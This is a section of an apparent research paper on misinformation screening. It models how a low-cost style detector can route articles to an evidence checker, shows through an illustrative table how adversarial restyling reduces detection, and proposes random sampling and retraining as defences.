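### Using style to choose what to check

Checking everything against evidence would take a lot of computation. With ordinary instructions, the agents in the study by Bi and colleagues used between 23,000 and 43,000 tokens per question. At that rate, checking one claim in each of 10,000 articles would take 230 to 430 million tokens. A platform could instead use a style detector, which needs little computation, to decide which articles to check first, and leave the verdict to the evidence checker and human reviewers. In 2017, Potthast and colleagues considered style suitable for this kind of initial screening.

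The earlier style detector catches 80% of false articles and flags 10% of honest ones. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 articles are false, and that an evidence checker rejects 80% of the false articles it receives and 5% of the honest ones. The second row shows the results if restyling halves the share of false articles the style detector catches.

| How the platform chooses | Articles checked | False articles among them | False articles caught | Honest articles wrongly rejected |
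|---|---|---|---|---|
| By style | 1,070 | 80 | 64 | 50 |
| By style, after restyling | 1,030 | 40 | 32 | 50 |
| At random | 1,070 | 11 | 9 | 53 |

The style detector would wrongly reject 990 honest articles if it gave the verdict by itself, but only 50 are wrongly rejected when it just selects articles for the checker. Even after restyling has halved the share of false articles it flags, the detector sends the checker almost four times as many false articles as random choice would. It would be worse than random choice only if it flagged less than 10% of the false articles.

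Restyling still helps the attacker in such a system, because articles that look sober skip the evidence check. The same rewrite might also cause both layers to miss false articles. If the evidence checker missed 30% of the claims it would otherwise detect, the system would catch 22 false articles instead of 32.

These figures are only an illustration. Bethany, Ou, He and their colleagues each attacked evidence checkers directly, without a style detector in front, so their results don't show how well the two work together. Wei and colleagues list testing defences under a limited budget as an open challenge. A useful trial would give an attacker access to the whole system and count how many false articles reached readers, how many honest ones the system held back and how much the checks cost.

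A platform can make a sober style less useful for avoiding checks by also choosing articles to check on other grounds, such as how fast they are spreading or whether their publisher is new. It should also check a random sample of the articles that the style detector passed. In the restyled example, 60 of the 8,970 unflagged articles are false, so a sample of 500 would contain about three. The sample would catch few falsehoods, but the platform could use it to estimate roughly how many the detector was missing. It could also retrain the detector on the disguised articles it found, which it would never collect if it checked only flagged articles.
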